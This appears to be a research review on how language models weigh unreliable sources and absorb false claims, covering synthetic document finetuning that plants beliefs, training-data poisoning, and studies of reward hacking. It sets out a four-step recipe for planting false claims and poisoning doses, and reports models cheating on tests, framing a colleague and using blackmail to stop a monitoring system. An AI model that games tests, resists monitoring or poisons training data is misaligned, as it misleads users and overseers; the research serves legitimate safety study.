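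The models could use explicit negative information: when the professor thought the answer was *not* X, both moved away from X. But they evidently failed to work out that when a source that is always wrong picks X, the answer is also not X. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the hinted option's odds by about half on average, though much less than the dog did. The prompt described the source, so the models did not need to detect that it was unreliable. They failed to use what they had been told, but in models this small that may reflect weak reasoning as much as misplaced trust.

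Training that rewards agreement could produce this behaviour. Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial questions with hints from an informative source and a useless one, then rewarded it equally for following either. The model learned to follow the useless source too, though less than the informative one. They don't claim that this happened to Qwen or Gemma.

### Separating a belief from a fact

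To discount a claim, a model also has to track who believes it separately from whether it is true. Someone who says "I believe that cracking my knuckles causes arthritis" is wrong about arthritis but does hold the belief. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this distinction. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), tested 24 models on 13,000 questions.

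All the models had trouble acknowledging that a user held a false belief. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 64.4 per cent when the belief was false, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from over 90 to 14.4 per cent. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, the most recent models were more than 90 per cent reliable at judging whether statements were true, so ignorance of the facts doesn't explain these results.

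This error is almost the reverse of copying a figure from fan fiction, because the models recognised the falsehood but failed to report accurately that someone believed it. They may have corrected the user too readily, which would be a problem with how they interpret questions rather than with what they can represent. In either case, they confused whether a claim is true with whether a person believes it.

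### Can a better prompt help?

If a model can recognise a bad source but doesn't act on it, a reminder might help, though reminders were not enough in these studies. The SMeL Test included one in every prompt, and the models still made the errors described above. More specific reminders have had some success. Wu and colleagues asked models to consider the YouTube channel's intentions and incentives in recommending the product. This raised the correlation with the ideal listener in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, but the highest was still only 0.31. When Guo and colleagues placed a hint in a retrieved document and added an explicit warning not to trust it, the hint had less influence but still moved the answers towards it.

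Pradhan and Goley tried a checklist that named the exact statistical errors to look for. They measured its effect in threads where the analyst disagreed with everyone else, using

weight on the analyst = (model's estimate − others' average) / (analyst's estimate − others' average).

If the others average 82 per cent and the analyst says 49, a model that answers 55 has given the analyst a weight of 27/33, or 0.82.

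| Model | Impossible statistics: weight before and after the checklist | Valid statistics: weight before and after the checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

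Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that the checklist produced blanket scepticism instead of discernment is too pessimistic, given their own figures. They reason that every model that gave less weight to the impossible statistics also gave less to the valid ones, but the difference between the two weights grew for all six models. GPT-5.4 gave much less weight to the impossible statistics and only slightly less to the valid ones. Opus and Sonnet did become warier of the valid statistics, while Qwen and OLMo gave more weight to the impossible ones than before.

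A checklist like this has little practical use because whoever writes it must already know what is wrong. Pradhan and Goley also tried a more general instruction to check that each source's statistics were consistent. Only Opus became much better at telling the two kinds apart, and the difference in the weight it gave them grew from 0.01 to 0.20.

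## What happens when a model is trained on a false claim, even one marked as false?

When a model copies a figure from fan fiction in its prompt, the mistake affects only that conversation, but if a developer trains the model on the same story, the figure could appear in its answers to anyone. Slocum and colleagues trained models on false claims, with and without warnings, and tested how firmly the models then believed them. They wanted a reliable way to change what models believe, which could be useful for AI safety, so they counted it as a success when a model believed the false claims.

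### Planting a false claim

Their main method, synthetic document finetuning, trains an existing model on many machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. One of their claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake version, bakers also use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
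2. A language model lists kinds of documents that might support the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It thinks of specific documents of each kind, writes them, then criticises and revises them.
3. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document, and mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train the model to predict the text of the mixture, much as in pretraining, but not to predict the tag.

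The synthetic documents supporting each claim average about 500 tokens and total about 20 million. Generating them cost about $80 per claim with the model the researchers mostly used. In most experiments, they trained the assistant version of Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a much smaller set of adjustments to them.

They compared this with two other ways of planting a claim. The first was a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. They wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the most effective one. The second was a direct edit to the weights, meant to replace one association (cakes and 350°F) with another.

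The 24 false claims ranged from nearly absurd to quite believable. The cutoff in the table is the date when the model's training data end.

| Grade | Number of claims | Example | What the model already knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge contradicts it on inspection |
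| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Some training documents describe what really happened |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Syria's President Assad failed in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data contradicts it |

Slocum and colleagues class the cake claim as egregious.

### Does the model use the claim?

Slocum and colleagues first tested generality, meaning whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write a recipe web page and software for a smart oven. They also asked it about safety rules in commercial bakeries, which depend on how hot the ovens get, and asked it to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out.

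Trained models applied the planted claims in many contexts, but less often in practical tasks when the claims were egregious. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to estimate the chance of finding planets around other stars. Another had learned the false claim that traders unconsciously choose prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. When someone asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, it recommended the extra courses and cited brain-scan research that existed only in the synthetic documents. The documents were all in English, but trained models gave false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

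The system prompts had much the same effect, while direct edits mostly failed. So using a claim in many different tasks is not enough to show that a model believes it. The model may only be acting as if the claim were true, as many models did with the sources in the previous section.

### Does the model keep the claim under pressure?

The robustness tests showed the difference between training and prompting more clearly. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution, but in the synthetic documents it passed with 52 per cent of the vote. Slocum and colleagues told the trained model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. It still answered that the amendment had passed, while a model that had only received the story in its system prompt answered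 that voters had rejected it.

The other claims followed a similar pattern, except that trained models gave up some of the least plausible ("egregious") ones. When asked to find the error in a text containing the planted claim, the models usually missed it unless the claim was egregious. When shown an egregious false story alongside the true one, they did not often choose the false one.

The researchers also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Trained models usually kept defending the claim, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent of it. This test is weaker than it sounds, at least in the published Kansas example, where the opponent argued mainly that a narrow vote could not have changed the law so quickly. That is a poor argument because the vote actually had a different result.

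Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen 3 32B, an open reasoning model, and encouraged it to think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one answer about cakes, Qwen mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still gave 450°F. Models switched between the false claim and the truth partway through their reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth for egregious claims and away from it for more plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues suggest that developers may not have trained these models to question their own beliefs, so the result may not hold for newer reasoning models.

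The trained models gave the false answer much less often when a web search returned a detailed account of the true situation. But a search result that supported the false claim misled ordinary models to a comparable degree, so the improvement probably comes from a general tendency to defer to search results rather than any special ability to recognise the truth.

A trained model might also be only pretending to believe a claim. To test this, the researchers invented situations in which a wrong answer would cause harm. An ordinary model told to pretend a claim was true often stopped pretending in these situations. The trained models kept to the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff much more often. This is some of the better evidence that training did more than teach them to pretend.

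### What do the model's activations show?

The third test used truth probes to examine the model's internal representations. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 statements that put real companies, artists, plants and so on into the right or wrong category. They then applied it to the planted claims and counted a success only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the true alternative as false.

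Both training and prompting usually achieved this, except with the most egregious claims. Since prompted models gave up the same claims under pressure, this kind of probe can't distinguish a lasting belief from a story the model is temporarily going along with.

The researchers therefore tried a stricter method. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained it. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. They included planted true claims because a probe could otherwise identify the false ones just by detecting material from recent synthetic documents.

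This adversarial probe detected most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all five claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. It found no consistent difference between these eight claims and real knowledge.

When the probe did flag a claim as false, it wasn't necessarily detecting disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that it relied partly on relevant signals, such as activity associated with conspiracy theories and false geography, but also on how normal or unusual a statement seemed. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly have been detecting the word choices of the model that wrote them.

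### How much do quantity, variety and reputation matter?

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about a claim. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and egregious claims needed more. For plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set of documents worked about as well as training on a larger set. For one egregious claim, about a supposed custom among programmers, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones lowered the belief rate from 80 to 50 per cent.

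With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, a more varied set led a model to use the claim much more in indirect tasks but had little effect on its answers to direct questions. It also helped if the documents supported the claim directly and agreed with one another. Making them more realistic helped much less.

The researchers tested open models with between one and 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones adopted the false claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones. The researchers could not train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on documents, so they trained it on synthetic conversations, and it also adopted the claims strongly.

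The apparent reliability of the documents had little effect. The models believed the claims to the same extent whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

This doesn't mean that models always ignore who is speaking when they train on a text. Within each version, all the documents had the same kind of source and supported the same claim. Good and bad sources never disagreed, so training did not reward telling them apart.

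### Putting a warning on every document

Slocum and colleagues then marked the documents as false. In one version, a sentence at the top of every document stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. The researchers also tried a more conspicuous label, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan".

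When asked, models easily identified these documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still instilled belief in the claims. The warnings clearly weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on others. Making the warnings longer or more striking didn't change this. The results were similar when the researchers trained the models on conversations instead, with the warning in either the user's question or the assistant's answer.

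The ordinary Llama model rated the unmarked documents on most subjects as highly likely to be machine-written, but it still learned from them. In another experiment, the researchers first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning, and found that knowing about the method did not protect the model from it.

One change did prevent the false beliefs. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which the system prompt described the story, called it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. The assistant in these conversations spoke as if cakes bake at 450°F. After training, the model no longer gave the false answers without the system prompt.

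An instruction to pretend worked less well at the top of ordinary documents than in conversations. In documents, it prevented belief in the egregious claims and reduced belief in others on some tests, but only in conversations did it work for every grade of claim. A web page can't easily use this protection. If the *Harrow Vale Gazette* printed "April Fools" above its story about bicycles, the model would still be training on a newspaper page and not on its own answers in a role.

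### Why would training bypass a warning?

Slocum and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may not use its ability to recognise false documents while training on them, or it may recognise that a document is false and absorb the claim anyway.

Training doesn't require a model to evaluate a document, so it may never do so. This would fit Pradhan and Goley's finding that probes detected a signal of validity only when models reviewed a claim by itself. Sutradhar and Roger provide some evidence against this explanation. They put false statements in a system prompt and measured how strongly the model's activations indicated falsehood. In the ordinary model, the signal was already present at the end of the statement. However, that model could tell from its own knowledge that the statements were false, so the result doesn't show whether a written warning produces the same signal.

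A simplified calculation shows that this training mixture gives a model little reward for connecting the claim with the warning, even if the model recognizes the warning.

Suppose that each synthetic document mentions the baking temperature once, and that the model starts by giving 450°F a probability of 1 per cent. Raising this to 99 per cent lowers the loss by about 4.6 per document, or about 184,000 over 40,000 documents. As in the Harrow Vale example, the model could learn a narrow change, which applies only after a warning, or a broad one, which applies to any text about cakes. The broad change raises the loss only when an ordinary page gives the temperature as 350°F. If 10 of the 40,000 web pages do so, it raises the loss by 10 × 4.6 = 46. The narrow change is still better, but the difference of 46 is tiny compared with the reduction of about 184,000 from either change.

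The tag in step 3 provides some evidence that a model can learn a claim separately from the marker attached to it. Slocum and colleagues added the tag because models trained without it kept bringing up the planted subject in unrelated conversations. Models trained with the tag did this much less but believed the claim about as strongly. They had evidently learned from the tag when to raise the subject, but the claim still affected their answers when the tag was absent. The tag didn't mark anything as false, so this is only indirect evidence about warnings.

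Neither explanation accounts for why warnings helped with egregious claims. Perhaps the model already has a firm answer to return to. Experiments by Hasson and colleagues found something similar in human readers, who remembered that a statement was false more reliably when its falsehood was informative. A model that rejects the claim in a document about cakes can still answer 350°F, but one that rejects a claim about Roman concrete may have no definite answer to give instead. The Kansas claim doesn't fit this idea very well, because the prompted model could recall that 59 per cent of voters had rejected the amendment, yet warnings helped little with claims of that grade.

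Slocum and colleagues think that pretending works because training then changes the part of the model that plays roles and leaves its ordinary answers unchanged. This would fit Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to speak as Darwin without adopting many of his mistakes. There may also be a simpler reason. A model whose system prompt contains the whole story and an instruction to act as if it were true can already produce most of the false answers, so its loss on them starts low and training has less to change.

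### Can a belief about training change what a model learns?

Developers can't mark every false page on the internet with an instruction to pretend. They might instead teach a model in advance what certain training material means, and hope that this changes what it later learns from that material. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Shallow Beliefs*, although they studied behaviour, not factual claims.

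They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Earlier research had found that models that learn to do this can also start to misbehave in other ways, such as by cooperating with malicious users. Using a system prompt during training that describes the cheating as acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior. This technique, called inoculation prompting, resembles the instruction to pretend because both give the model a harmless reason to produce the unwanted text.

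Jose and Stastny tested whether a planted belief would work as well as a prompt. They generated about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. The documents totalled about 200 million tokens, roughly ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used per claim. After training on these documents, Llama 3.3 70B described reward hacking favourably, maintained this view in debates, and judged its own cheating more leniently.

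They then gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and rewarded it for passing them. It could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. Once it had learned to cheat, the researchers averaged ten scores of its general behaviour, including one for whether it would frame a colleague. A higher average meant worse behaviour.

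The planted belief did not protect the models. In four training runs, models with the belief ended with averages of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without it. Inoculation prompts kept the average close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

One of the ten tests gives the model a chance to use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system. The model with the planted belief already did badly on this test before it learned to cheat, which complicates the comparison, so the next table leaves the test out.

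| Model | Average before the programming problems | Average after learning to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Llama with the planted belief | 0.298 | 0.432 |

Learning to cheat made the ordinary model only slightly worse on these nine scores, so there was little harm for the belief to prevent. The much larger decline in the model with the belief is more informative. Jose and Stastny suspect that their documents, which were meant to break the connection between cheating and bad behaviour, strengthened it. The example they publish does open with a cautionary story about an AI system that exploited the scoring of a boat-racing game.

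In a further experiment, a planted belief did shape later learning. Jose and Stastny generated about 19,000 documents in which AI systems that cheat also tend to judge actions by their consequences, a link the model didn't otherwise make. They trained a model on these documents and then taught it to cheat. Afterwards, it cited consequences much more often when explaining its moral judgements. Neither the documents nor the training to cheat had much effect alone.

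Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association that affects later training, but do not easily override an existing one. They tested one model on one set of programming problems, and they acknowledge that a larger or better-designed set of documents might have worked.

This result is a reason to be careful with the tests of belief described above, because a model could call a source unreliable, defend that opinion in a debate, and still learn from the source as before. But the link between an unfamiliar newspaper and unreliability would be new to the model, and in Jose and Stastny's experiments the new link was the one that carried over into later learning.

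### Does fine-tuning exaggerate the problem?

The results of these experiments may not apply to pretraining. Half of the documents in Slocum and colleagues' mixture supported a single claim, and the model saw them at the end of its training, with almost nothing to contradict them. In pretraining, a model that reads the Hogwarts novels also reads many texts that call Hogwarts fictional, and ordinary models learn to treat it as fiction.

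The calculation about cakes supports this objection. With 10 ordinary recipes in the mixture, the broad change added almost nothing to the total loss. If the mixture contained 40,000 recipes that gave 350°F, the broad change would raise the loss as much as it lowered it, and the model could reduce its total loss only by connecting 450°F with the warning. The same warning might therefore work much better in a corpus that also contains plenty of accurate text on the subject.

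The narrow training data also appeared to affect how the models handled other text. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents giving a false account of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, then asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesman. A model trained without the usual precautions put the drug and its invented trial results into the plot. In a small model, activations on unrelated web pages also contained traces of the planted subject.

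These side effects don't explain the beliefs. When the researchers added ordinary web pages and the tag, the models mentioned the planted subject much less but still believed the claim. However, the web pages were on random subjects, so they made the training less narrow without providing evidence against the claim. Even if this result answers the objection about narrow training, it doesn't answer the one about missing evidence.

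The objection is more reassuring for some falsehoods than for others. Thousands of texts explain what a well-known novel or a famous hoax is. An obscure hoax may have no such texts, although it also tends to appear in far fewer documents than the 2,000 or more that these experiments needed. The worst case would be a campaign that publishes thousands of varied documents on a subject that hardly anyone else writes about, because its share of the text on that subject would be close to the false documents' share in the fine-tuning mixture.

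A direct test would add the same false documents, with and without warnings, to the pretraining data of otherwise identical models, but training several large models from scratch is very expensive. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) explores grafting beliefs from one checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) to another as a possible substitute.

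## How much false text changes a model, and how far does the change reach?

Slocum and colleagues used thousands of varied documents to plant each false claim, and the models then applied many of the claims in unrelated tasks. A model that sees the same few false sentences repeatedly might change less, perhaps only on questions that resemble those sentences. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested how far such a change reaches. They taught models false capital cities, then had them answer questions in a game that depended on knowing the capitals.

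### A guessing game with false capitals

Tian and Rizoiu further trained copies of eight existing models. One copy of each model trained on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and another copy trained on true statements in the same positions. The second copy provides a comparison, because any further training can change how a model answers.

The main experiment added 1,000 statements for each chosen country. In the runs that Tian and Rizoiu describe most fully, the added statements followed five sentence patterns, and the training data still included 465 true statements about each capital.

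The direct test measured whether a model rated the true or the false city as the more probable way to complete a sentence about a country's capital. In the game, a less direct test, each board showed eight cities, including the true capital and the false one, so picking at random would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Without seeing the board, the model answered seven questions such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A simple program then picked the city that best fitted the answers. The program always followed the same rule, so its picks could change only if the model's answers did.

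| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | False capital picked in the game, after true → false training | True capital picked in the game, after true → false training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
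| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Every model almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but training on false text raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

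Most of this gap appears when the question changes form. The smallest model chose the false capital 94.5 per cent of the time when it had to choose among all eight cities by name. When it had to answer a yes-or-no question that distinguished between the two capitals, its answer favoured the false one only 42.4 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 per cent after training on true text.

The program's rule then reduced the effect further. Exactly four of the seven questions separate any two cities, and the false capital usually needs three of those four answers to beat the true one. If each answer favours the false capital with a probability of 0.424, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least three is

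4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 0.21.

This is close to the observed 21.3 per cent, although the calculation ignores ties and the other six cities. So part of the gap comes from a rule designed to tolerate a wrong answer, and false text might do more harm in a task without such a rule.

Qwen3.5-9B is the most informative case because it played almost perfectly after true training. After false training, it nearly always preferred the false capital in the direct test, yet its answers still led to the true capital in 96.1 per cent of games. It had evidently kept the true capital and could use it. Repeating a false sentence seems to have changed how the model completes similar sentences much more than which facts it uses in other tasks. More varied text might give a different result, since Slocum and colleagues found that variety made models use a claim more in indirect tasks.

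### When a correct answer hides a change

A model can also pass the direct test and still make worse decisions. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three training runs). For the smallest model, those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its pick moved from the true capital to the false one. For the second-smallest, they accounted for 12 of 18. When two models that had both trained on true statements were compared, the corresponding numbers were only 3 and 1.5.

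The direct test missed this because it records only which city is more probable. For the true capitals that stayed more probable than the false ones in the smallest model, the typical ratio of true to false probability, measured per token, fell from about 100 million to about 1.2 after false training.

The false statements also caused other mistakes. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so most of the new errors named other cities. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best overall match may be Madrid. Someone checking only for "Berlin" would miss these errors.

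A false claim can also have more influence once a model has written it down. Tian and Rizoiu asked Qwen2.5-1.5B about the currency used in the capital of Chile. When the model gave only the answer, it correctly wrote "Chilean peso". When it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Over 231 questions about currencies and continents, the model gave the answer for the false city 63 times when it named the capital first, and once when it did not. Only four of the questions passed the researchers' strictest checks, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the results suggest that written reasoning could bring a false claim into an answer that would otherwise have been right.

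### The arson story without the number

Misinformation outside the laboratory usually comes as a story. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. But according to a police update of 6 January 2020, 183 was the number of people who faced legal action of some kind, which could be as little as a caution, and police had charged 24 people over fires they had allegedly lit deliberately.

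Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on these posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral background text. (They call the model Qwen3.5 in the main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix.) The 100 false passages made up 1.76 per cent of the training text. The researchers repeated each kind of training three times and asked every resulting model 12 questions, including requests for summaries and public briefings. No question contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson.

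| Training text | Answers that assert arson arrests | Answers that give a wrong number of people charged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Thirteen of the 15 assertions came in reply to questions that did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 included the number 183, while others put the number of arrests at 13 or 133. Tian and Rizoiu compare this with human memory, which keeps the gist of a story longer than its exact figures. Training on the corrected posts mostly prevented the false accusation, but it did not teach the models the right number. Their answers often stated that police had charged 14 people.

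A further experiment varied the number and the accusation separately. Its passages gave either 24 or 183 people, and described them either as charged over alleged deliberate fires or as arrested for arson. With the arrest wording, the models' answers presented arson arrests as fact in seven of 12 cases when the number was 24 and in eight of 12 when it was 183. With the charges wording, none did. The arrest wording taught models the accusation even when the number was correct, so checking only for wrong numbers would miss it.

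Models also repeated the exact false number less often as training went on, but its effects remained. About a quarter of the way through, models trained on the false posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies about how many people police had charged. By the end, they gave it in three. Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100, as a decision based on the number might require. The true figure of 24 is below both. Over the same period, wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Most of the early replies of 183 had become 133, which is still above both limits.

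Some of these errors were unrelated to the posts, since wrong results also rose from 55 to 68 after neutral training. The fairest measure of the harm is therefore the difference between 86 and 68 at the end. The evidence on the story is stronger because the model almost never asserted that there had been arson arrests after neutral training. But that evidence comes from one set of claims and three training runs, in which false answers ranged from two to eight out of 12.

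Putting accurate information in the prompt helped. When the prompt explained the difference between the legal categories, without giving any numbers, the models trained on false posts made no claims of arson arrests in 12 answers. The effect may last only while the explanation is in the prompt.

### Does training on the truth repair the damage?

In the bushfire experiment, the corrected posts replaced the false ones, so the results don't show whether a model can recover after learning a falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu tested recovery in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the capitals.

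Further training on geography statements that left out the affected countries didn't correct the models' false answers. Afterward, the models began their answers with the false capital for 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

Training on true statements about the affected countries restored the direct answers. In one study, the false statements had completely replaced the true ones during the earlier training. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96 per cent of direct comparisons, but picked it in only 10.8 per cent of games, slightly less than chance. Models that had never trained on false capitals picked the true capital in 88.4 per cent of games after the same extra training.

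In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, models that had learned false capitals still picked the true one in 81 to 94 per cent of games before correction, and their play collapsed during the correction. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the factual answer but not the decisions built on it. This is misleading, because learning the false capitals had done little damage to those decisions.

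The corrected models were no longer acting on the falsehood either, and picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games. They answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was correct, so they had apparently lost the ability to answer the game's questions. The earlier false training must have contributed, since the same correction did not harm the other models in this way, but Tian and Rizoiu have not identified how.

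The damage was much smaller when the earlier training had included true statements alongside the false ones. After correction, these models preferred the true capital in 98.8 per cent of comparisons, and their accuracy in the game fell from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent. They were not consistently worse than models that had never trained on the falsehoods.

The corrected models retained a trace of the false capitals. When told to use the false capital, they did so in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for models without the false training. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a model that discounts a claim well should still retain it.

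### Falsehoods in pretraining

All these experiments changed models that had already finished pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each. In one experiment, 0.1 per cent of the data favoured chosen answers to comparisons between products or between facts. The factual answers were always false, such as that California is larger than Texas. After post-training had turned the models into assistants, they still leaned towards the planted answers more than assistants trained without the planted text, even when the questions were worded in new ways.

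This is the best evidence here that falsehoods from pretraining can survive the later stages of training. Tian and Rizoiu's result with geography statements makes it less surprising, since the post-training taught general helpfulness and safety and did not address the planted claims. But Zhang and colleagues measured only whether the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative, and the capital game shows that such a test can reveal little about a model's decisions. Zhang and colleagues also trained their models on only about 5 per cent of the text available for the full version.

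Much smaller shares of false text can have some effect. In *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a popular training dataset contains false medical information. AHRQ, a US health agency, says in its summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), that even a small amount could make models harmful. NYU Langone, the medical centre whose researchers took part, reports that corrupting 0.001 per cent of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

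Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, a press report on the study, puts this dose at one million of 100 billion tokens, or about 2,000 articles, and the increase in harmful content at 4.8 per cent. That average effect is modest, and smaller than the report suggests when it calls the models "likely" to propagate errors. It is still a concern in medicine, where one wrong answer can do serious harm. Alber and colleagues had clinicians judge whether passages written by the models were harmful, without telling them which model had written each one, so the result can't be compared directly with a rate of false belief.

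### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

The studies look very different depending on how one measures the dose.

| Study | Amount of false or planted text | Share of the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | 1,000 statements for each of 11 countries | About 35% of tokens |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | 100 passages, or 4,500 tokens | 1.76% of tokens |
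| Zhang and colleagues | 100 million tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
| Alber and colleagues | 2,000 articles, or one million tokens | 0.001% of tokens |

Zhang and colleagues planted about 22,000 times as much text as the bushfire experiment did, but that text made up a share of their data about 18 times smaller. The bushfire dose would therefore seem unrealistically high if measured only as a share of the data, but tiny if measured only by amount.

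The two measures also lead to different predictions about larger models, which train on more text. Suppose the 2,000 medical articles were in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens instead of 100 billion. Their share would fall to 0.00001 per cent. If the share determines the effect, the articles would have very little effect, and it would take 200,000 of them to match the original share. If the number of articles determines the effect, the same 2,000 would do as much harm in the larger corpus.

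Some evidence suggests that the number of documents matters more than their share of the training data. Digital Watch's *Study warns that LLMs are vulnerable to minimal tampering* reports on research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which around 250 documents were enough to plant an unwanted behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But the behaviour was unusual and did not involve a factual claim, so the rest of the training data probably contained little that contradicted it. A false claim about a capital city is different because other documents give the correct city.

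For factual claims, the share of text on the same subject that is false may therefore matter more than either measure. Tian and Rizoiu gave the two smallest models 465 true statements about each capital along with the false ones. With 500 false statements, the models preferred the false capital in 54.5 per cent of direct tests, and with 1,000 they always did. These results are roughly what one would expect if the models followed the majority, as Krestnikov's did when the errors were coherent.

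But the larger dose increased both the number of false statements and their share, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Repetition may also have its own effect. *Layer of Truth* (2025) compares repeated misinformation in training with the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable after hearing it several times. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to keep the false text the same and vary only the amount of accurate text on its subject.

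### Would a standard test detect the change?

General tests of knowledge are unlikely to reveal a few planted falsehoods. The medical paper *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes a study as finding that corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. This seems to be the data-poisoning study published in *Nature Medicine*.

Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model then gave the wrong location in all 12 questions written to test the false claim. They also gave it MMLU, a standard test with 14,042 questions on 57 subjects. Only six of those questions mention the spleen. Two are about its location, and the model answered both correctly.

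The overall score can also overstate the effect of false text. It fell by eight points after the false training, but a copy of the model trained on true statements about the spleen lost almost as much, so nearly all of the decline came from the extra training itself.

### How chatbots handle propaganda and false claims

Two tests from August 2026 reached different conclusions about finished language models, the kind most people use. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They based their questions on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI-written summaries that appear above search results did worse.

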